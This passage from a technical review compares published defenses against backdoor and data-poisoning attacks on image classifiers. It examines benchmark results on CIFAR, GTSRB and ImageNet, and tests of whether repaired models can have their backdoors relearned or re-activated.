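- **LMR**, from Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), estimates the target class and trains the network to score it well below the best alternative on clean images of other classes. It then prunes the final-layer inputs whose link to that class changed most.

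The authors chose very different comparisons:

| Defense | Attacks | Datasets in the main tests | Poisoning ratios | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | 8 | 3 | 1%, 5%, 10% | yes | no | yes | yes |
| PGBD | 9 | 5 | mostly 1% | no | yes | yes | no |
| D3 | 7 | 3 | mostly 10% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LMR | 12 | 3 | 10% | yes | no | no | no |

Only the D3 paper compares its method with both 2018 baselines and both of the 2024 study's strongest methods. IMS is the only newer defense with results for the full range of attacks, networks, poisoning ratios and clean data budgets in that study.

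Dunnett and colleagues say that IMS outperforms fine-pruning, which few later pruning methods had done consistently. At every data budget, IMS had a lower median ASR and restored more correct answers, but it also lost more accuracy. With 100 images per class, it lost 6.5%, compared with 0.4% for fine-pruning. IMS did not beat FT-SAM on any measure at that budget. Its clearest advantage over FT-SAM is in restoring correct answers with only 2 images per class.

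Yang and colleagues tested LMR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using a 1% sample of the test set as clean data. Across nine ordinary attacks, the average ASR was 24.64% after fine-pruning and 0.53% after LMR. Average clean accuracy fell from 95.55% to 89.26% with fine-pruning, but only to 95.03% with LMR. Across three other attacks, whose backdoors stay dormant until someone compresses the model, the average ASR was 58.51% after fine-pruning and 0.72% after LMR.

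RNP also beat fine-pruning on Yang and colleagues' nine ordinary attacks, with a median ASR of 1.16% against 8.21% and higher median accuracy. This contradicts the 2024 ranking, but the tests used 10% poisoning and an ordinary ResNet, which suit RNP. LMR's results come from the same favorable setting. They also don't show whether LMR improves on the best older methods, because the comparison left out FT-SAM and SAU.

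**Comparison with fine-tuning and FT-SAM**

Amula and colleagues tested defenses at the low poisoning ratios where FT-SAM had struggled in the 2024 study. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over six attacks at 1% poisoning. MCL, another retraining method, needs a known or reconstructed trigger.

| Defense | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.25% | 91.96% |
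| Fine-tuning | 64.57% | 93.23% |
| NAD | 34.45% | 89.10% |
| FT-SAM | 30.76% | 93.04% |
| I-BAU | 7.35% | 84.43% |
| MCL | 3.16% | 84.27% |
| PGBD | 2.97% | 87.59% |

PGBD removed far more of the backdoors than FT-SAM but lowered accuracy by about 4 points, while FT-SAM did not lower it. I-BAU had a much lower ASR than plain fine-tuning, the opposite of the 2024 result. However, the fine-tuning baseline may have been unusually weak. Amula and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.0001 for all their experiments. If that includes fine-tuning, they fine-tuned at a hundredth of the rate Xu and colleagues used, and even fine-tuning at that higher rate removed none of Xu and colleagues' backdoors in ten epochs.

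Another test used sunglasses, tattoos and masks as triggers in a face-recognition task. With sunglasses, PGBD lowered the attack success rate from 86.19% to 4.97%, while FT-SAM lowered it only to 25.97%. But PGBD also reduced clean accuracy more, from 93.33% to 71.67%, compared with 89.35% for FT-SAM.

D3 reduced the ASR of six attacks on CIFAR-10 to between 0.04% and 1.31%, with clean accuracy above 90% in every case. On Tiny ImageNet with a transformer network, the Blended attack's ASR was 4.48% after D3, 6.52% after SAU, 12.35% after FT-SAM and 18.56% after fine-tuning. D3's clean accuracy was 73.13%, well above SAU's 67.56% but slightly below that of FT-SAM and fine-tuning.

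In the same paper, Neural Cleanse, an older method from 2019, left an average ASR of 1.61% over six attacks on GTSRB with 10% poisoning, compared with 46.66% for ANP, 52.38% for fine-tuning and 64.94% for fine-pruning. It also slightly raised clean accuracy. Neural Cleanse did much worse in the 2024 study, which tested it only on CIFAR-10, so its rank depends heavily on the conditions.

Most of these methods also rely on settings that a defender would find hard to check. Amula and colleagues chose PGBD's settings by a manual grid search. D3's recommended values differ between simple and complex tasks, and Iwahana and colleagues set a weight in their 2025 method to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on GTSRB and 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet. For IMS, a small change can decide whether the defense works. Against Input-Aware on GTSRB, raising the weight that limits pruning from 10, its default, to 15 increased ASR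 from 1.1% to 52.1%, while the accuracy loss rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%. A defender who measured only clean accuracy would have had almost no sign that the repair had failed.

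## Whether the results hold on larger datasets and other networks

Most defenses do worse on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published results for the far larger ImageNet-1K, where almost every defense they ran either left the backdoor in place or ruined the model. However, only two of the defenses that finished running work by repairing an already trained network, and both used default settings suited to much smaller problems.

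### What defense papers usually test

Abad and colleagues surveyed 181 papers from nine leading AI and security conferences, plus the papers on fine-pruning and STRIP, two popular baselines published elsewhere. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, and ResNets were the most common networks. The five most frequently tested attacks and the five most common baseline defenses all date from 2021 or earlier.

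They conclude that 73% of the defenses were tested only on MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that papers most commonly used three datasets, since a paper limited to MNIST and CIFAR-10 can use at most two. The 73% may instead be the share of papers that used at least one of these two datasets, possibly alongside others, which would be a much milder criticism.

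About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack to survive it. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Only about 5% reported the defense's running time, which determines whether it can be used on a large dataset.

### The experiments

Abad and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K with four networks: ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They list 16 defenses but elsewhere count 15. Their main results cover 13, because they tested Neural Cleanse and two others only as detectors. They describe the study as more than 3,000 experiments. The 2,798 that finished, excluding those for two of the detectors, took more than 170 days of computing.

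The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is a single adversarial perturbation that works on many images, and Narcissus keeps the correct labels on the images it poisons. CIFAR-100 was the only dataset on which all five worked. Without a defense, AdvDoor's average attack success rate (ASR) never exceeded 6% on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, and Narcissus's never exceeded 2%. The ImageNet-1K results therefore cover only the other three attacks.

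The study left out plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), FT-SAM and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), so it provides no evidence on whether the strongest repair methods in the other comparisons work at this scale.

### From small datasets to ImageNet-1K

Neural attention distillation (NAD) and PDB did best on the two smaller datasets. PDB works during training, when the defender plants their own backdoor to counteract the attacker's. On MNIST, PDB kept about 99% clean accuracy with an average ASR below 10%. On CIFAR-100, NAD kept about 65% to 75% clean accuracy on the convolutional networks, with an average ASR of about 25%. Both methods reduced ASR to 1% or less against the simpler triggers but failed against Narcissus, which raised that average.

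The table shows averages over attacks and networks with 5% of the training images poisoned.

| Defense | What it does | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | repairs the model | 61.8% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | repairs the model | 38.6% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| PDB | changes training | 62.2% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | changes training | 53.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% |
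| Trap and Replace | changes training | 53.3% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Spectral signatures | filters training data | 55.0% | 15.5% | 97.7% |
| Metasift | filters training data | 12.2% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| BadExpert | detects triggered inputs | 82.2% | 76.9% | 69.0% |

With 1,000 classes, a model that guesses or always gives the same answer has an accuracy of about 0.1%. NAD's ASR of 50% therefore probably reflects only how often the ruined models predicted the target class. NAD's average ASR was also 50% on models that had not been attacked. At 0.5% poisoning it was 42.9%, or three sevenths, which would be the average if three of seven runs produced models that always predicted the target class and the other four never did.

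Metasift was the only defense that kept accuracy high and ASR close to zero. Across the four networks, its clean accuracy ranged from about 66% to 80%, with an ASR of at most 1%. But Metasift needs the training data, from which it selects a subset it identifies as clean. It also left models with 12% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Surprisingly, Metasift succeeds on ImageNet-1K but fails on CIFAR-100, the easier dataset. This may be because the ImageNet-1K networks started from weights already trained on clean ImageNet images. Further training on a small clean subset would preserve their accuracy without introducing the backdoor, while a network trained from scratch on a small part of CIFAR-100 would learn little. If so, Metasift's result depends more on the starting weights than on how well it filters.

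### Defenses applied to clean models

Abad and colleagues also ran each defense on unpoisoned models to measure how much it harms them. The first row here gives the average clean accuracy of the four undefended networks.

| Defense | CIFAR-100, no attack | ImageNet-1K, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| ABL | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| PDB | 71.6% | did not finish |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 0.1% |
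| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | did not finish |

NAD lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-100 models by about 12 points, and I-BAU lowered it by about 40. These models had no backdoor, so removing one can't explain the losses. ABL did not harm clean models, but at 0.5% poisoning its accuracy on ImageNet-1K fell to 0.2%.

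Small differences in these averages mean little, because Abad and colleagues leave out configurations in which a defense failed to run. BadExpert's average on clean CIFAR-100 models was 82.4%, higher than with no defense. The undefended networks also average 82.4% when VGG-19 is excluded, so BadExpert probably has no VGG-19 result. Metasift's apparent gain on ImageNet-1K arises because the baseline in the first row is slightly too low. The unattacked ResNet-18 reached only 57.7%, while the poisoned ones reached 64% to 65%.

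### Transformers and other networks

A defense that works on convolutional networks may fail on a transformer. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to part of the network and then replaces that part, left DenseNet-121 with an ASR of about 7% and a clean accuracy of about 63%. On ViT-B/16, it kept accuracy fairly high but left an ASR of about 51%. On MNIST, many defenses that preserved the accuracy of all three convolutional networks damaged the transformer. This pattern reversed on ImageNet-1K, where ViT-B/16 with Metasift was among the best combinations. However, NAD and I-BAU ruined all four networks there.

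Not every repair method fails this way. In the D3 paper's tests of a transformer on Tiny ImageNet, SAU and FT-SAM each left the Blended attack with a low attack success rate.

The network also affects how strong the backdoor is before any defense. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 models, the Blended attack had an average ASR of 99.5% on ViT-B/16, about 50% on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and 37% on VGG-19. A defense could therefore leave a lower ASR on VGG-19 than on ViT-B/16 without removing more of the backdoor.

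Wu and colleagues also found that attacks whose triggers vary between images were generally weaker on VGG-19. To look for the cause, they gave each network equal numbers of clean and triggered images and recorded which images activated each neuron most strongly. For each layer, they took the neuron with the highest share of triggered images among those that activated it most. These shares correlated with the ASRs of the three networks they compared, and in VGG-19 the shares were sometimes very low even in the last layers. Unlike the other two networks, VGG-19 has no shortcuts between layers, and Wu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may amplify the backdoor. They call these observations preliminary, and comparing three networks that differ in many other ways can't isolate the effect of shortcuts.

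Dunnett and colleagues found that FT-SAM's typical results were fairly stable across networks, but its worst results involved a trade-off. Networks with smaller maximum accuracy losses tended to have higher maximum ASRs.

### A consistency score that rewards failure

In full, Abad and colleagues' consistency score across datasets, the mean absolute difference score (MADS), is

$$\text{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)} - \mu_{d,e}\right|$$

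Here $d$ is the defense, $E$ is the number of experimental settings, $|D|$ is the number of datasets, $\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)}$ is the ASR on dataset $i$ in setting $e$, and $\mu_{d,e}$ is the mean of those ASRs over the datasets.

A defense that leaves an ASR of 60% on all three datasets has a score of zero. If a new version removes the backdoor completely on MNIST and performs the same on the other two datasets, the ASRs are 0%, 60% and 60%, with a mean of 40%. The score worsens to (40 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 26.7 because the results are less consistent, even though the defense is better.

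A defense that ruins every model can also look consistent if the ruined models don't favor the target class. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the three lowest MADS scores. I-BAU reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to nearly zero. Abad and colleagues say Trap and Replace did too, but its average accuracy there was about 14%, which could mean that it ruined all but one of the networks. PDB did not finish on ImageNet-1K, so its score presumably reflects only the two datasets on which it worked. MADS is therefore informative only for defenses that have a low ASR and good clean accuracy on every dataset.

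### Repeated runs and timeouts

Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defense, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable across runs for most defenses, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of them.

On the largest dataset, compatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within ten hours, and other runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. Abad and colleagues attribute the long running times to repeated optimization and to grouping images by their features, as compatibility clustering does, both of which scale badly with the size of the dataset. Some defenses also took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, possibly because they kept searching for a backdoor that wasn't there.

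### Why the studies disagree about the poisoning ratio

BackdoorBench found that heavier poisoning often makes a backdoor easier to remove, while Dunnett and colleagues found that it makes little difference to most methods. Abad and colleagues conclude that defenses get weaker as poisoning increases, but their CIFAR-100 results support this for only some types of defense. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) after each type of defense is applied.

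| Defense | What it does | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | filters training data | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Compatibility clustering | filters training data | 55.9% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% |
| Metasift | filters training data | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Scale-Up | detects triggered inputs | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| BadExpert | detects triggered inputs | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 98.7% |
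| I-BAU | repairs the model | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| NAD | repairs the model | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| PDB | changes training | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Trap and Replace | changes training | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |

ASR rose steeply with the poisoning ratio for the filters and detectors, barely changed for I-BAU, and was lower at 20% poisoning than at 0.5% for the last three. AIBD, another repair method, is an exception. Its ASR rose from zero to 23.1%, but its models had only about 3% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues also found that ASR rises with the poisoning ratio for defenses that filter the data. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of defenses, since Dunnett and colleagues tested only repair methods, while most of the defenses in Abad and colleagues' study are not repair methods.

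Two features of the averages exaggerate the remaining trends. First, the comparison has no row for undefended models at each poisoning ratio, although attacks usually get stronger with more poisoning. BadExpert's ASR may have risen because it missed most triggered images while the attacks got stronger. Second, the mix of attacks changes, because Narcissus can't poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100 and is therefore missing from the 5% and 20% columns. NAD's average ASR fell from 33.2% at 1% poisoning to 20.5% at 5%. Removing an attack with an ASR of 84% from a group of five would lower the average by about that much. Narcissus averaged 69% across the four undefended networks and 84% on ResNet-18, so its absence could explain most of the fall.

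*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the defense FST, provides stronger evidence that fine-tuning works better against heavy poisoning. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at poisoning ratios from 0.5% to 20%. Against BadNets, Blended and SSBA, fine-tuning worked when at least 10% of the images were poisoned and failed at 5% or less. Retraining only the final layer, which left the network's internal features unchanged, gave the same pattern. At high ratios it reduced ASR below 5% for all four attacks, but at 0.5% and 1% the average ASR stayed at about 91%.

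This second method can't alter the features, so it can succeed only if clean and triggered images already have different ones. In plots of the features for Blended, the two kinds of image formed separate groups at 10% poisoning but overlapped at 1%. Min and colleagues then replaced the final layer's weights with random ones, froze that layer and retrained the rest of the network, which forces the features to change. Average ASR at the two low poisoning ratios fell to 15.11%, compared with 74.36% after plain fine-tuning. This supports their explanation that light poisoning leaves the backdoor entangled with ordinary features. Wu and colleagues' explanation, that the victim model fits its clean images too closely for fine-tuning to change it much, could also be true.

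The two groups' results still differ for Blended and SSBA at 10%, where fine-tuning failed in BackdoorBench's runs. The learning rate may explain the difference, since Min and colleagues tried three values between 0.01 and 0.03.

Dunnett and colleagues' medians can hide opposite trends, and their ratios of 1% to 10% cover a narrower range than those in either of the other large studies. They also base their conclusion on eight of the better methods, which don't include plain fine-tuning. The one clear exception they report, a higher ASR for FT-SAM at low ratios, is consistent with Min and colleagues' results.

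The same poisoning ratio also means more poisoned images on a larger dataset. At 0.5%, an attacker poisons 250 images on CIFAR-10 but more than 5,000 on ImageNet-1K. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) poisoned 2,000 images, or 0.16% of ImageNet-1K, to plant a backdoor that can push an image into any of the 1,000 classes. Similar classes have triggers with parts in common, so learning one trigger helps the network learn the others. ASR averaged 80.1% over all classes with 2,000 poisoned images and 95.5% with 5,000. An attack with a low ratio can therefore still be strong on a large dataset. The universal attack also undermines Neural Cleanse's test for outliers, because every class has a backdoor.

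### Whether the settings or the methods fail

Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the settings in its official code and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. I-BAU is probably one of them, because Zeng and colleagues developed it on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, mostly with 5,000 clean images, which would be only five per class on ImageNet-1K. *Trap and Replace* (2022) reports that I-BAU's default settings, which suited a fairly small convolutional network, gave unsatisfactory results on a more common design, so a search for new settings was needed.

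Tuned versions of NAD have also done far better on ImageNet images. *Trap and Replace* reused NAD's published settings because the network was the same, but *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) describes a search over the learning rate and the distillation weight $\beta$ on ImageNet data, probably a subset with far fewer classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR.

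| Attack | $\beta$ = 5,000 | $\beta$ = 7,000 | $\beta$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79.98% / 24.65% | 76.88% / 16.99% | 67.55% / 2.51% |
| Blended | 79.98% / 88.34% | 74.88% / 15.12% | 53.75% / 2.99% |
| WaNet | 79.65% / 76.06% | 77.63% / 61.54% | 74.88% / 28.58% |

NAD's fall to 0.1% is thus probably due to poor settings, especially as it happened on all four networks and even without an attack. The learning rate, for example, could have been too high for the task. A real defender would notice the collapse from clean accuracy alone and try again with gentler settings.

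But tuning doesn't make NAD reliable. The setting that nearly eliminated Blended lowered accuracy by 26 points compared with the gentlest setting, and no setting in the table removed WaNet. The best setting also depends on the attack. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) includes a grid search in which a setting of 2,000 eliminated BadNets with 93.5% clean accuracy but left Blended with an ASR of 99.3%. Raising the setting to 2,500 reduced accuracy on the BadNets model to 19.7%. On the Blended model, a defender who watched only clean accuracy could have raised it to 5,000 and kept 93.3%, but the ASR would still have been 62.4%.

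## Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

Suppose three defenses each reduce the attack success rate (ASR) of the same backdoored model to 3%. After the first, the model classifies 91% of triggered images correctly. After the second, it classifies only 55% correctly and gives 42% a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose. After the third, it also classifies 91% correctly, but brief retraining on data that includes a few triggered images brings ASR back to 95%.

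The attack success rate is the same in all three cases. Robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly, reveals the problem with the second defense but doesn't distinguish the first from the third. The third defense has suppressed the backdoor without removing it. To show that a defense has removed the backdoor, an experimenter has to check that the repaired model is about as hard to backdoor again as a never-poisoned model trained the same way.

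### Triggered images that get another wrong label

Wu and colleagues report robust accuracy for some of BackdoorBench's repaired models. All six CIFAR-10 results in this table have an attack success rate (ASR) below 2%. The poisoning ratio was 10%, and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) used a threshold of 0.4.

| Network | Attack | Defense | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
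| PreAct-ResNet18 | BadNets | Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | 82.96% | 0.00% | 88.78% |
| PreAct-ResNet18 | BadNets | ANP | 85.37% | 1.20% | 84.69% |
| PreAct-ResNet18 | SIG | ABL | 56.90% | 0.00% | 61.12% |
| PreAct-ResNet18 | SIG | ANP | 81.36% | 1.98% | 58.32% |
| ViT-B/16 | SIG | Fine-tuning | 44.46% | 0.78% | 25.92% |
| ViT-B/16 | BadNets | ABL | 10.00% | 0.00% | 11.11% |

After ANP, the BadNets patch hardly affects the model, but SIG's stripes still lower its accuracy by about 23 points, even though the two attacks' ASRs differ by less than a point. In the last row, the model probably gives every image the same label, which isn't the target class. That label would be correct for a tenth of all test images and a ninth of those outside the target class, which matches the two accuracies exactly.

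On the BadNets model, ABL's robust accuracy (88.78%) is higher than its clean accuracy (82.96%) because robust accuracy leaves out images of the target class. If the patch no longer affects the model, the model also gets 88.78% of clean images from the other nine classes right, so it must recognize only about 31% of clean target-class images to average 82.96% overall. ABL therefore seems to have lowered ASR partly by making the model less likely to predict the target class, even when it is correct.

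Wu and colleagues compare datasets by the share of triggered images that get a third label, neither the attacker's target nor the correct one. This share is 1 minus the sum of ASR and robust accuracy. It grows with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They attribute this to the correct label being harder to recover when there are more candidates.

Ordinary errors account for part of this pattern. Even a perfect repair would leave a gap about as large as an unattacked model's error rate, which is far higher on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. But the error rate is lower on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, so it can't explain why the gap is larger on GTSRB. Dunnett and colleagues also found worse recovery on GTSRB.

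A small gap between robust accuracy and 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR) is a good sign only when ASR is low. The undefended ViT-B/16 with the Blended backdoor has no gap, because its ASR is 99.72% and its robust accuracy is 0.28%.

### Relearning from a few triggered images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how easily repaired models relearn their backdoors. They briefly retrained each model on a small, almost entirely clean dataset that included a few triggered images with the attacker's label (at most ten for CIFAR-10).

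The paper that introduces the defense PAM compares it with ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST (an earlier method by the same researchers), and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The controls were a matching model that was never poisoned and a backdoored model repaired using the real trigger with correct labels, which a real defender couldn't do. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of each for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, averaged over three runs.

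| Model | Average before relearning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | Label-consistent after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned twin | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% | 87.3% |
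| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100.0% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 4.6% |

By the usual measure, the five existing defenses had all succeeded. After relearning, their ASR was above 50% in all 20 cases.

The twin is an essential control because any network can learn a new backdoor from enough triggered images. Min and colleagues used few triggered images for this reason, and they note that ten BadNets images would have greatly raised the twin's ASR too. The test therefore shows that an attacker can backdoor either a repaired model or a clean one, but needs fewer triggered images for the repaired model. The second control shows that a defender with the right information can remove a backdoor from an existing model.

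To find out why the other repairs failed, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired model, $W_1$:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

The mixture is the repaired model at $t = 1$ and the backdoored model at $t = 0$. With the existing defenses, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once $t$ fell below 0.5. With the model repaired using the real trigger, ASR stayed low until $t$ fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. The researchers conclude that ordinary repairs stop too close to the backdoored weights.

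PAM (path-aware minimization) tries to move the model further away. Like FT-SAM, it computes each training step at shifted weights, but it shifts them toward the backdoored model:

$$W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert_2}$$

Here $W$ is the current weights and $\rho$ is the size of the shift. The training data are clean images and BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers, all with correct labels. PAM lowered clean accuracy by about 1.9 points on average. When BTI-DBF was combined with ordinary sharpness-aware minimization, the ASR after relearning was above 90% on all four attacks, so the direction of the shift seems to matter.

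PAM's results depend on $\rho$, which Min and colleagues set separately for different attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the Blended attack, the attack success rate (ASR) after relearning was 33.29% with $\rho = 0.1$ and 2.69% with $\rho = 0.5$, while clean accuracy differed by 0.7 points. They suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed floor, such as 92%. PAM was also less effective on Tiny ImageNet, where ASR for SSBA reached 14.26%.

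### Re-activation with an altered trigger

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) left the repaired model unchanged and searched for one slight change to the trigger that would make the model give the attacker's answer again. Depending on the test, the attacker could read the repaired model's weights, could only send it images and see its scores, or had no access to it and had to develop the change on copies repaired with three other defenses.

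These are average ASRs over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with a PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% poisoning.

| Defense | Original trigger | Altered, full access | Altered, queries only | Altered, no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% | 99.16% |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% | 99.51% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% | 85.18% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% | omitted |
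| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% | 70.33% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% | 80.55% |

The published no-access results for FT-SAM are identical to I-BAU's full-access results on all seven attacks, almost certainly because of a copying error. The no-access tests also limited the size of the change differently from the full-access tests, which may be why some attack success rates are higher without access.

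The query-only averages understate the threat because the search sometimes made the trigger less effective, and a real attacker would keep whichever version worked better. After NAD, for example, the original Blended trigger had an ASR of 47.64%, while the altered one had an ASR of 14.14%.

A high attack success rate with an altered trigger doesn't prove that the original backdoor survived, since small, well-chosen changes can make clean models misclassify images too. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the same search on clean models. The results for repaired models are averages over all the attacks and defenses.

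| Dataset and network | Full access: clean models | Full access: repaired models | Queries only: clean models | Queries only: repaired models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |

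On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, most of the rise in ASR would have occurred without any backdoor. I-BAU's average with full access was no higher than that of the clean models, and the averages for SAU, NAD and FST with queries only were lower than the clean models'. The evidence for leftover backdoors is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where repaired models were about 31 points more vulnerable than clean models with full access.

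Min and colleagues had the same problem with their own re-activation method, which at first also fooled clean models. After they added a penalty to discourage this, the method raised ASR by an average of 66 points in repaired CIFAR-10 models but had little effect on clean ones. The penalty partly explains the small effect on clean models, but the method would be unlikely to separate the two kinds of model so well unless the repairs had left part of the backdoor in place.

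Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the network. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares how the neurons most affected by the trigger respond to triggered images in different models:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{rep}} - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}$$

$S^{(l)}_{\text{rep}}$ and $S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}$ are the similarities of the repaired and clean models' responses in layer $l$ to those of the backdoored model, with identical responses scoring 1. $N$ is the number of layers. If the repaired model's similarity is 0.8 in every layer and the clean model's is 0.4, the coefficient is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. FST had a high coefficient despite its low attack success rate, while SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had relatively low coefficients. For most attacks, the backdoor was also easier to re-activate in models with higher coefficients.

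The coefficient may overestimate how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired model starts from the backdoored weights, so even after the backdoor is completely removed, its neurons would probably resemble the backdoored model's more than a separately trained clean model's do. A model repaired with the real trigger would be a better zero point than the clean model.

### Whether the ranking changes

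Both tests change the ranking, but the new rankings differ. In the ResNet-18 table, FST had the lowest average ASR of the five existing defenses before relearning and the second highest after it. FT-SAM went from the highest to the second lowest. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, FT-SAM had the lowest average after relearning, at about 57% on each. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, however, it had the highest average of the three existing defenses tested, at 91% and 87%, while BTI-DBF had the lowest, at about 60%.

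I-BAU was the worst defense in the ResNet-18 relearning test but had the lowest ASR when an attacker with full access altered the trigger. This may be because I-BAU trains a network to resist small changes to its input, while relearning changes the weights. Its lead over the other defenses depends on a single attack, Input-Aware, where ASR was 21.78%. On the other six attacks, ASR was between 89.58% and 99.63%.

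SAU did fairly well throughout the altered-trigger tests, but Min and colleagues didn't include it in their relearning tests. PAM was the only practical defense that consistently withstood relearning, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test it against altered triggers.

### When it is enough to stop the original trigger

It is reasonable for a defender to consider only the original trigger if the attacker can't adapt, for instance because they poisoned a public dataset and don't know who trained on it, or because the trigger is a sticker already on a road sign. This also assumes that the model won't be trained further on data the attacker can reach, since a handful of triggered images can be enough to restore the backdoor.

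The reply is much weaker if the attacker supplied the model. That attacker still has the backdoored original and can run published defenses on it and adjust the trigger before using it against the defender's copy. The no-access tests simulate this situation, and their average ASRs ranged from 70% to over 99%. Zhu and colleagues report no clean-model control for these tests, so some of that success may again be unrelated to the backdoor.

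If the attacker can read the repaired model's weights, even complete removal may offer little protection. On CIFAR-10, such an attacker could fool a clean PreAct-ResNet18 85% of the time. Adding random noise to every input is a poor defense. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests on a model repaired with FT-SAM, noise that cut clean accuracy to 70.12% still left an attack success rate of 74.57%.

The owner can also activate a backdoor by accident when compressing the model. Some backdoors, including three that Yang and colleagues tested, stay inactive until then. If a model will run in compressed form, an experimenter therefore needs to measure ASR both before and after compression.
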